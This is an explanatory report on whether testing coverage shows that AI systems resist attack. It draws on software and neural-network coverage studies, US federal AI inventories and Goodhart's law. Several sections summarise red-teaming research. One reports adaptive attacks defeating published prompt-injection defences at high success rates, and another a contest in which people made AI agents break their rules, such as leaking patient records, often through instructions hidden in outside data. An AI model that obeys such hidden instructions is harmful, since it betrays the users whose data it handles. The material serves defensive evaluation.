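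A survey that asked each organisation for its coverage could produce a misleading figure if it averaged the percentages. Suppose one company has tested both of its two AI systems and another has tested 20 of its 200. The average of their percentages is 55%, but together they have tested 22 of 202 systems, or 11%. An organisation's head office can make the same mistake by averaging its departments' percentages, so each department should report how many systems it has and how many it has tested.

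## Whether higher coverage means greater robustness

Suppose the firm with 24% coverage identifies its unlisted systems, hires more testers and reaches 100%. Its board would probably conclude that attackers are less likely to succeed. That follows only if the tests exposed the systems' flaws, the owners repaired them, and the repairs hold against attackers who try something new.

Let *c* be the share of the firm's flaws that are in systems its testers have attacked, *d* the share of those flaws that the testers found, and *r* the share of the found flaws that the owners repaired properly. Then:

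share of flaws removed by testing = *c* × *d* × *r*

With full coverage, *c* is 1. If the testers then find 60% of the flaws and the owners properly repair 80% of those, testing has removed 48% of the flaws. Inventory coverage is a rough estimate of *c* if the untested systems have about as many flaws each as the tested ones. It doesn't measure *d* or *r*, and raising it could lower *d*, because a firm that triples its coverage with the same number of testers has a third as much time for each system.

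Attack coverage is more relevant to *d*, because testers who try more types of attack should find more flaws. Software researchers have spent decades studying whether, similarly, tests that cover more of the code find more flaws.

### Code coverage and software faults

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs, the largest with about 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random sets from the tests that each program's developers had written, with 1,000 sets of each size from three tests upwards. To measure how well each set caught faults, they used a tool that makes thousands of copies of a program and puts one small error in each. In refund code, for example, the tool might reverse a condition so that the manager sees refunds under £100 instead of over £100. A set catches the error if at least one of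 its tests fails.

They compared the sets using Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 if the set with higher coverage catches more errors in every pair, and 0 if coverage doesn't predict which set catches more. A value of 0.5 means that the set with higher coverage is the better one in 75% of pairs. When they ignored the size of the sets, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 for all five programs, which looks like strong evidence that sets with higher coverage catch more errors.

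But a larger set of tests usually runs more code and also catches more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection always fell. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, and to about zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times. Stricter kinds of coverage, such as branch coverage, predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did. A red team with high attack coverage may likewise find more flaws mainly because it made more attempts.

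Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) in challenging this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They point out that a developer may write a test because some part of the program lacks one, and that developers don't draw tests at random until they have a fixed number. Writing tests to fill gaps makes the set larger, so comparing only sets of equal size can hide part of the benefit of aiming for coverage.

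They also object that if almost every random set of tests of a given size catches a fault, any measure has little variation to explain. For one fault they examined, 91% of sets containing a tenth of the available tests caught it, and this alone limited the possible correlation to 0.56. The objection applies most directly to studies of one fault at a time. Inozemtseva and Holmes scored each set against thousands of errors, so their scores could vary more.

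Chen and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real faults from past versions of Java programs. They built sets of tests by adding a test only if it covered something new, and repeated this 100 times for each fault. On average, these sets were more likely to catch the fault than random sets of the same size. The advantage is limited because coverage can't be used to choose more tests once a set covers everything it can. They got the best results by switching at that point to tests that caught new artificial errors.

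This evidence supports using coverage to choose the next test more than using it to grade past tests. For the refund assistant, an empty cell in the attack matrix is a good reason to try that attack, but a full matrix is much weaker evidence that the testers found most of the flaws.

One result is more encouraging for comparisons between organisations. Chen and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, which compared 250 Java projects with one another rather than different sets of tests for the same program. Tests in projects with higher statement coverage caught considerably more artificial errors, and the relationship was stronger for developers' own tests than for automatically generated ones. Perhaps careful teams both cover more code and write better tests. If so, high coverage could be a useful sign of a careful team, but it would stop being one if managers required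 it of careless teams too.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage works poorly for a neural network, because the network can run the same lines of code for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a replacement called neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed the threshold) ÷ (all neurons)

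Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network in which the same input covers four neurons (67%) with a threshold of 0 but only one (17%) with a threshold of 0.75.

In early work, *DeepXplore* generated inputs that had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. Retraining networks on these inputs improved their accuracy by up to 3%. These results show that the method produced useful training examples, but they don't show that coverage made them useful.

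Harel-Canada and colleagues tested that more directly. They took two standard methods for altering images to fool a network and added a second goal, activating more neurons. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks that recognised objects, read handwritten digits or steered a car. If neuron coverage were a good target, sets with higher coverage should have contained more images that fooled the network. Only two of 64 results showed a strong relationship in that direction, and 33 showed the opposite. Higher coverage also went with less natural-looking images in 44 of the 64.

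Part of the explanation may be that an attack with two goals does worse at each of them. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but they don't claim that it is useless.

Earlier researchers may have wrongly credited high coverage for the faults their tests found. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that high-coverage tests more likely found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs than because coverage was high. Red-team results could be misread in the same way. A skilled team may try many types of attack and find many flaws, but an unskilled team that tries the same types will not necessarily find as many.

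Newer measures have brought new problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reviewed Neural Coverage, which rises as neurons' outputs become more spread out. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from one neuron, the variance, a standard measure of spread, is 100. Adding tests that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the measure falls even though more tests have been run. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the total. Kim and colleagues found that the result then depends on the order of the tests, and that shuffling the same images could lower it by up to 10.42%.

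Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A large set of ordinary tests can have high coverage without triggering a failure, and a single test that does trigger one covers very little. They write that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real neural-network faults, which makes it hard to tell whether any coverage measure predicts them.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that ordinary requests and jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) activate a language model's neurons differently. A detector built on this difference told the two apart with 93.61% accuracy. The detector could help flag attacks, but this result doesn't show that testing more neurons makes a model harder to attack. The shop can't measure neuron coverage because the vendor doesn't give it access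 to the model's neurons.

### Coverage claims by security products

Vendors of endpoint detection products, which watch laptops and servers for signs of an attack, label their detection rules with techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Customers can then compare products by the share of techniques each covers. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) found that products covering the same technique do not consistently cover the same real-world threats. In their conference slides, they warn against reading the figure as "99% Coverage = 99% Secure".

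A technique is a category of attacks, so a single rule can count as covering it while missing many of the attacks in it. The same could happen if the shop bought two automated testing tools that both claimed to cover instructions hidden in documents. One might try only scanned forms and the other only spreadsheets, so the shop would need to see the individual attacks to know whether the tools overlapped.

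### Defences that passed their first tests

Testers can also miss a flaw when they try the right type of attack but don't adapt it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences for language models. Most had blocked nearly all attacks in their inventors' evaluations, which typically used fixed sets of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs with modest computing budgets.

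Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead used attacks that improved in response to each defence. Some came from automated methods and others from a contest with more than 500 participants. Most defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The table gives some of the automated results:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
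| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasises the user's request so that the model doesn't lose sight of it | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
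| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences with different tasks and attack methods. Comparing two tests of the same defence is more informative. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, while an adaptive search on the same benchmark reached 96%. Both tests used instructions hidden in outside data, so they would fill the same cell of an attack matrix, and a reader who saw only the coverage figure could not tell the two results apart.

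The researchers gave themselves advantages that many real attackers lack. They assumed a large computing budget, chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, and gave the search access to the detectors' confidence scores. They wanted to find out whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take, so the 96% does not predict how often the shop's customers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks.

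The result undermines the common inference that a system is robust because it survived an evaluation. Nasr and colleagues write that surviving an evaluation is necessary for a claim of robustness but not sufficient. If the shop's testers run a fixed list of attacks and none succeeds, they have shown only that the assistant resists that list. For tier 3, the shop also requires adaptive attacks, which give a clean result more weight.

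### A contest against AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest held over about a month in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by revealing a patient's medical records to someone else. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, in 44 simulated scenarios.

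Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. That is only about 3.4%, but every model repeatedly broke the rules for every kind of behaviour the contest targeted. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run red teams, so their models would probably have counted as tested in an inventory, but the models still failed when enough people attacked them.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt caused a violation for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. After ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers had kept only attacks that worked. However, the attacks also succeeded on two models that had not been in the contest, so their success didn't depend only on quirks of the original targets.

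Attacks often transferred between models, especially models from the same developer. If the firm's 25 systems built on one vendor's model have all passed their own tests, the results are not 25 independent pieces of evidence.

More capable models were only slightly harder to break, and the relationship was inconsistent. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but it was not proportionally more robust. An organisation could not have relied on buying a more capable model to make up for weak testing.

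All of these models are old, and the 2026 results described earlier for Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 suggest that some newer models resist attack better. But those tests used automated attackers, so they don't show how the same models would perform against 2,000 people competing for money.

### Where broader testing helped

The contest also provides some of the best evidence for testing more widely. Violations occurred in 5.7% of sessions when participants attacked through the chat and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in outside data. The scenarios differed between the two groups, so the channel may not explain the whole gap. But a team that tested only the chat would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable these agents were.

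Using several kinds of tester also helped. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while their human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven, since it sets more than 500 people against one program, and most organisations could not hire that many. But it does show that people found flaws the program missed. A standard that requires both manual and automated attacks should therefore raise *d*, the share of flaws that testers find.

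Training on varied attacks can also improve a defence, but only under certain conditions. Developers trained MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers on several kinds of attack, but both defences still failed against adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of altered images did little against new attacks. Networks became meaningfully robust only when developers generated fresh attacks against them throughout training, and only to the kinds of attack used in that training. Training a model on past red-team findings may therefore stop those attacks but do little against new ones.

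Some repairs, such as enforcing the £100 limit inside the refund tool, don't depend on recognising an attack, so they also work against new attacks. Broader testing is most likely to make a system safer when it leads to repairs like these.

### An untested system and a tested one

The formula at the start of this section explains why low and high coverage are not equally informative. Neither *d* nor *r* can exceed 1, so the share of flaws that testing has removed can't exceed *c*:

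| Coverage (*c*) | Lowest possible share of flaws removed | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0% | 24% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Low coverage limits how many flaws testing can have removed, but high coverage doesn't guarantee that it removed any. If the firm has attacked systems containing 24% of its flaws, at least 76% of the flaws remain, unless someone removed them by other means. If it has attacked every system, testing may have removed anywhere from none to all of the flaws. Inozemtseva and Holmes similarly conclude that, in software testing, low coverage may indicate that a set of tests is inadequate, but high coverage does not indicate that it is effective.

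An untested system may still resist attack if it has few permissions and well-written tools. The firm has no test evidence either way, but it knows which system to test next and who owns it, so the gap is easy to act on. A flaw that testers missed in a "tested" system is harder to deal with, because nobody knows it is there and the inventory gives no reason to look again before the next scheduled test.

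Even thorough testing can leave an attacker with a way in. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and testing and repair have a 90% chance of removing each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one flaw remains is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The system is much better than before, since on average one flaw remains instead of ten. But a single remaining flaw can still do serious harm, for example by letting a stalker obtain a customer's address.

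None of the studies above compares the number of AI incidents at organisations with high and low inventory coverage. A simple comparison could easily mislead. Organisations with dangerous systems have more reason to test them, so high coverage might go with more incidents even if testing prevents some. Organisations that look harder also find more incidents. Anthropic, for example, found its own incidents by searching its past test runs, and a less careful company with the same problem might have reported none.

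A firm can get better evidence by comparing its own systems. It could choose 20 in the same risk tier, ten with high attack coverage and ten with low, and have a new team attack each for the same number of days without seeing the earlier results. If the high-coverage systems have clearly fewer serious flaws, coverage is a useful guide to robustness in that firm. The comparison would not prove that testing caused the difference, because the better-tested systems might also have more careful developers. To find out whether testing and repairs reduce flaws, the firm could randomly select some of its poorly tested systems for broader testing and repairs, then have the new team attack both these and the remaining poorly tested systems before the remaining ones get the same work.

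## What happened when US agencies had to report testing

US federal agencies have to publish lists of how they use AI and, for some uses, state whether anyone tested the AI before it went live. They had until a fixed date to make those uses meet the rules or stop them, so they had a strong reason to make their lists look complete. The required testing need not be adversarial, and an agency could satisfy the rule by checking that a tool answers ordinary requests accurately. The case is useful for studying how organisations report testing under pressure, but it is poor evidence of how well their systems resist attack.

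### The rules and the deadline

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, health or access to a job. An agency that uses such AI must test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep people in charge of it, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

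The clause on testing calls for tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and does not mention attackers. An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's model may send the model questions and observe the answers, or give the vendor evaluation data and accept the results. The memorandum applies only to functions that rely on AI, so it could leave out the ordinary software around them.

Three exceptions let an agency keep using a system without completing every practice. The agency can run the system as a pilot of limited scale and duration, if its chief AI officer approves. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Finally, if the use belongs to a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, an official can explain in writing why this particular use is not. Each exception has a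 sensible purpose; agencies need pilots, for instance, to find out whether a tool works.

### Two percentages from the same 45 tests

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 3,611 uses for 2025, including 445 that agencies designated high-impact. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the same two totals. The unit is a use case, so one entry can contain several AI systems. For pre-deployment testing, the register gives these figures:

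| Agency's answer | High-impact uses | Share of all 445 | Share of the 127 with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 45 | 10% | 35% |
| In progress | 82 | 18% | 65% |
| Not stated | 318 | 71% | – |

These testing figures are less certain than the two totals because the register's compilers had to convert agencies' varied wording into standard answers. In the register's table, roughly seven in ten high-impact uses have no information on each safeguard, but the introduction mistakenly gives this as seven in ten agencies. The difference matters because one agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses.

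Neither 10% nor 35% is the testing coverage among systems that had to comply. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer the testing question only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The VA had 90 such uses in April, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, so it may have had no duty to answer for the other 125. Those 125 could explain more than a third of the 318 blanks.

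The right denominator is the number of deployed high-impact uses. If all 127 uses with an answer were deployed, that number is between 127 and 445, and coverage is between 10% and 35%. Some of the blanks were not permitted, however. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information, though that figure covers all the safeguards, not just testing.

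The 45 in the numerator is also hard to interpret. The question on the form is "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" The form has no field for the date, method or result, so readers can't tell how thorough a test was.

### A longer list without more AI

NASA listed 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the rise to changes in reporting requirements and feedback on the previous year's list, and said the agency's actual use had not changed much. The new list included research and development that NASA had not reported before. OMB exempts basic and applied research from reporting unless, for example, it is meant to build something for an agency to use, and agencies have long found that boundary unclear.

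Only one of NASA's 425 entries was high-impact. Without its 407 extra entries, the high-impact share of the whole inventory would have been 14% instead of 12%. The extra entries made no system safer, and they would also have lowered coverage if OMB had published it as a share of all uses.

Late entries caused a similar problem. FedScoop reports that the 2024 inventory initially had about 1,700 uses and later grew to 2,133. GovExec and FedScoop both give a 2025 total of 3,611, but GovExec compares it with a 2024 count of 1,757 and gets growth of 105%, while FedScoop puts growth at nearly 70%, which fits the later count.

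### Deciding what is high-impact

Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not. Including them would raise the number of high-impact uses from 445 to 555. If agencies had established testing for none of the 110, the 10% figure would fall to 8%. Many agencies argued that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studied the inventory at Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition was extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis, and that some officials might use the wording as a loophole.

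In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's own hiring office, advised agencies that four uses of AI in hiring, including résumé screening, are generally not high-impact if the responsible official independently reviews the underlying material. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026) quotes OPM's chief information officer, who wrote that agencies had too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. If he is right, some reclassifications correct excessive caution. But the exemption depends on how carefully an official reads the record behind an AI summary, and an inventory entry does not show that.

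Changes in definition make it hard to tell who is right. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained one. The Trump administration had narrowed the test from AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that was the principal basis for it. Some downgrades would have followed even if every official had applied the new test honestly, so the four-to-one ratio of downgrades to upgrades may be less suspicious than it looks.

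Differences between agencies are just as hard to interpret. The VA labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact (59%), while the Department of Health and Human Services labelled two of its 447 (0.4%), although Brookings counts 89 of those 447 as health or medical uses. The VA runs hospitals, so it probably has more AI that affects patients directly, but it may also have classified its uses more strictly. An agency that classifies strictly has more systems to test and will look worse in a ranking than one that labels almost nothing high-impact.

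"Principal basis" is the wrong criterion for adversarial testing. A tool that searches visa records may not make any decisions, but an attacker who manipulates it could still obtain personal data. The shop's risk tiers would account for this because they depend on the harm an attack could do.

### Changes around the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said it had removed its noncompliant uses and that its one remaining high-impact use had proper guardrails. However, NASA's inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and that no independent review had been completed. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor posted an update.

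Homeland Security posted one in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. The department had filled in most of the missing safeguard fields and had also changed several labels. The table combines some of its changes with those that other agencies made in April:

| Change | Agency's explanation |
|---|---|
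| VA moved four high-impact uses out of deployment or retired them | It had complied with OMB's requirements |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) downgraded a records system | It was checking the status of its existing uses |
| Department of Energy downgraded two Microsoft Copilot tools, its only deployed high-impact uses | No reply to FedScoop |
| Homeland Security downgraded a visa database with facial recognition | The output is not a principal basis for any decision |
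| Homeland Security downgraded a traveller identity tool and erased its safeguard answers | None in the inventory |
| Homeland Security moved a licence-plate reader back to a pilot and erased its safeguard answers | None in the inventory |
| Homeland Security upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact | None in the inventory |

The VA filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and reclassified four others as "pre-deployment". If those four had stayed in deployment with blank fields, the VA would have had complete entries for 90 of 94 uses, or 96%, instead of 100%. The VA did what the memorandum required if staff stopped using the four tools, but if they kept using them, only the reported figure improved. An inspector could find out from usage logs, but the inventory does not include them, so an outsider cannot tell which happened.

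Energy's downgrades may be reasonable, since Copilot mostly helps staff with office work. Calling the licence-plate reader a pilot is more doubtful, because it had been operational since September 2025 and a pilot is supposed to be limited in scale and duration. Its erased answers had all read "in progress", so the public lost little information. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, was more troubled by the traveller identity tool, because the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence.

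Some changes made the list more accurate. Homeland Security marked a translation tool as deployed, with a start date of June 2025, so the public learned about it a year late. It also retired a tool, in use since 2019, that scored immigrants on how likely they were to abscond. Wirtschafter guessed that the tool had not helped as intended. Its retirement is a legitimate reason to remove it from the denominator of the coverage figure.

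### Systems missing from the lists

All these figures leave out systems that agencies never listed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the inventories more than once. It reviewed the inventories of 23 agencies and recommended that 15 agencies update theirs to include required information and follow the guidance.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had 126 active AI uses on its internal list in June 2025. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. Over a quarter did not state the expected benefit, and nearly 10% did not give the use's status or stage of development. The list also omitted several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. Officials responsible for missing entries knew about the agency's AI rules but did not know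 that the rules covered AI bought under contract. Officials also did not know that ID.me, a contractor that verified taxpayers' identities, was using AI.

Agencies could leave these gaps without acting in bad faith. Early in 2025 the IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries because the AI governance team had lost staff. Officials told GAO that they preferred a partial entry to none, which makes sense for finding systems but leaves more blanks in the published figures.

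A list also goes out of date between editions. The FBI listed 50 AI uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer later mentioned 139 approved ones, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). "Approved" may include tools that nobody has started using, and the bureau said the additions would appear in its next annual inventory. The January list showed completed safeguards for none of the bureau's nine deployed high-impact uses. The officer said a review board handles testing for each use, so some testing may have gone unreported.

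Inspectors general have begun to check agencies' classifications and records. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and that its inspector general called in September for better classification of them. At the IRS, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined five deployed high-impact uses. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality testing. Staff said they had done the data checks, but nobody else can confirm this without records. All five uses helped select work for the agency and drew on the same data warehouse, so they do not represent every IRS system.

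The next inventories may not be comparable with these. On 29 September 2026 the White House ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies for now, but the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition. A broader or narrower definition could change the total again.

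### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. People now apply Goodhart's law more widely, to mean that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target. When nobody's job depends on a coverage figure, it rises mainly because people test more systems, but once there is a target, people raise the figure in whatever way is easiest.

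The firm with 20 high-risk systems has adequate, current tests for 12 of them, or 60%. Suppose its managers will get a bonus if that share reaches 80%. They could test four more systems to reach 16 out of 20, which would take 40 tester-days at ten days per system. Or they could spend an afternoon moving five of the eight untested systems into a lower tier and reach the same 80%, with 12 out of 15.

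The second route also changes what the figure means, because managers are likely to downgrade the systems that are hardest to test or most likely to embarrass them. The 15 systems left in the tier would then have unusually few problems, and the firm could have a higher percentage while knowing less about the systems it had downgraded.

The federal case fits this account but does not prove it. Agencies had easy ways to shrink the high-impact class, and several used them near the deadline. The inventories do not show why, and conscientious officials would also review their labels near a deadline. The target also had benefits. The VA completed 90 entries, Homeland Security filled in most of its blanks, and Labor says it stopped using tools that fell short. Some of that work might never have happened without a deadline.

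### Checks against gaming, and their costs

An organisation can raise its coverage without better testing by dropping systems, running easy tests, testing only part of each system or counting old results. The federal rules leave room for all four, and each calls for a different check:

| Way to raise the figure | Federal example | Check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop or downgrade untested systems | Traveller identity tool downgraded without a stated reason | Frozen list and logged exclusions | Staff time |
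| Run easy tests | Vendor may run the agency's evaluation data itself | Random re-testing | Tester-days that could go to untested systems |
| Test a narrow part of the system | Rules cover only the functions that rely on AI | Outside testers who help set the scope | Fees, and giving outsiders access |
| Count old results | Inventory form has no field for the test date | Comparing the tested version with the one in use | Keeping version records |

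A frozen list is a copy of the inventory that system owners cannot edit. The firm could make one on 1 July, then calculate its September coverage using both that copy and the current list. If managers had downgraded five systems in between, coverage would be 60% on the July list and 80% on the current one, and the risk committee would ask about the gap. Making the copy takes minutes, and comparing the lists might take a few hours each quarter. The firm still needs the current list because the frozen one leaves out systems launched since July.

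Public readers of federal inventories have to keep their own copies to track changes. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) includes a "2025" list first released on 10 February, with one file dated 7 April and another 4 May. FedScoop could describe Homeland Security's changes because it compared the July version of the department's inventory with the January version.

**Logged exclusions** explain the gap. Whenever a system leaves the list, moves to a lower tier or becomes a pilot, someone other than its owner records the reason, the evidence and the date, and keeps the old test results. At an hour each, logging the 110 federal uses that officials ruled out would take 110 hours. The firm can publish just the number of exclusions to avoid helping attackers. OMB already requires a written determination, and a public summary of it, for each presumed high-impact use that an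 agency rules out. Homeland Security's unexplained downgrade suggests that a written rule isn't enough. The person who maintains the list also has to be able to reject a change submitted without a reason.

**Random re-testing** is the most expensive check. Suppose four of the firm's 12 "adequate" high-risk tests were in fact too easy. If a second team repeats four of the 12 at random, the chance that it picks only good ones is:

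(8 ÷ 12) × (7 ÷ 11) × (6 ÷ 10) × (5 ÷ 9) = 14%

The team therefore has an 86% chance of drawing at least one of the easy tests. But four full repeats take 40 tester-days, which would be enough to properly test four of the eight untested systems and raise coverage to 80%. A shorter version takes eight days in total and gives the second team two days per system to try attacks listed as covered in the first report. It would probably miss subtle shortcomings, but it should expose a test that somebody barely carried out. The firm should draw the sample after owners submit their results, so that owners cannot prepare only the systems that will be checked.

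Outside testers are useful when the firm's own staff have agreed, perhaps without noticing, to leave out the awkward parts of a system. At an assumed £1,000 a day, a ten-day test costs £10,000, plus the time staff spend arranging access. A testing company that wants repeat business may avoid upsetting whoever hired it, so the risk committee should do the hiring, and can check the testers' work with planted flaws. Under OMB's memorandum, someone from the same agency who did not work on the system reviews its impact assessment. This is cheaper, and the reviewer knows the agency well, but may find it hard to embarrass a colleague.

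Comparing versions takes little work if the inventory entries are complete, because a program can then mark a result as out of date without anyone having to ask the owner. If version records are missing, someone has to reconstruct them for every system, which could take more time than the comparison saves. The firm can start with its high-risk systems.

Managers can also weaken the incentive by not tying bonuses to coverage. An employee who reports an unlisted AI system lowers the coverage figure that day, and the firm needs employees to keep reporting these systems.
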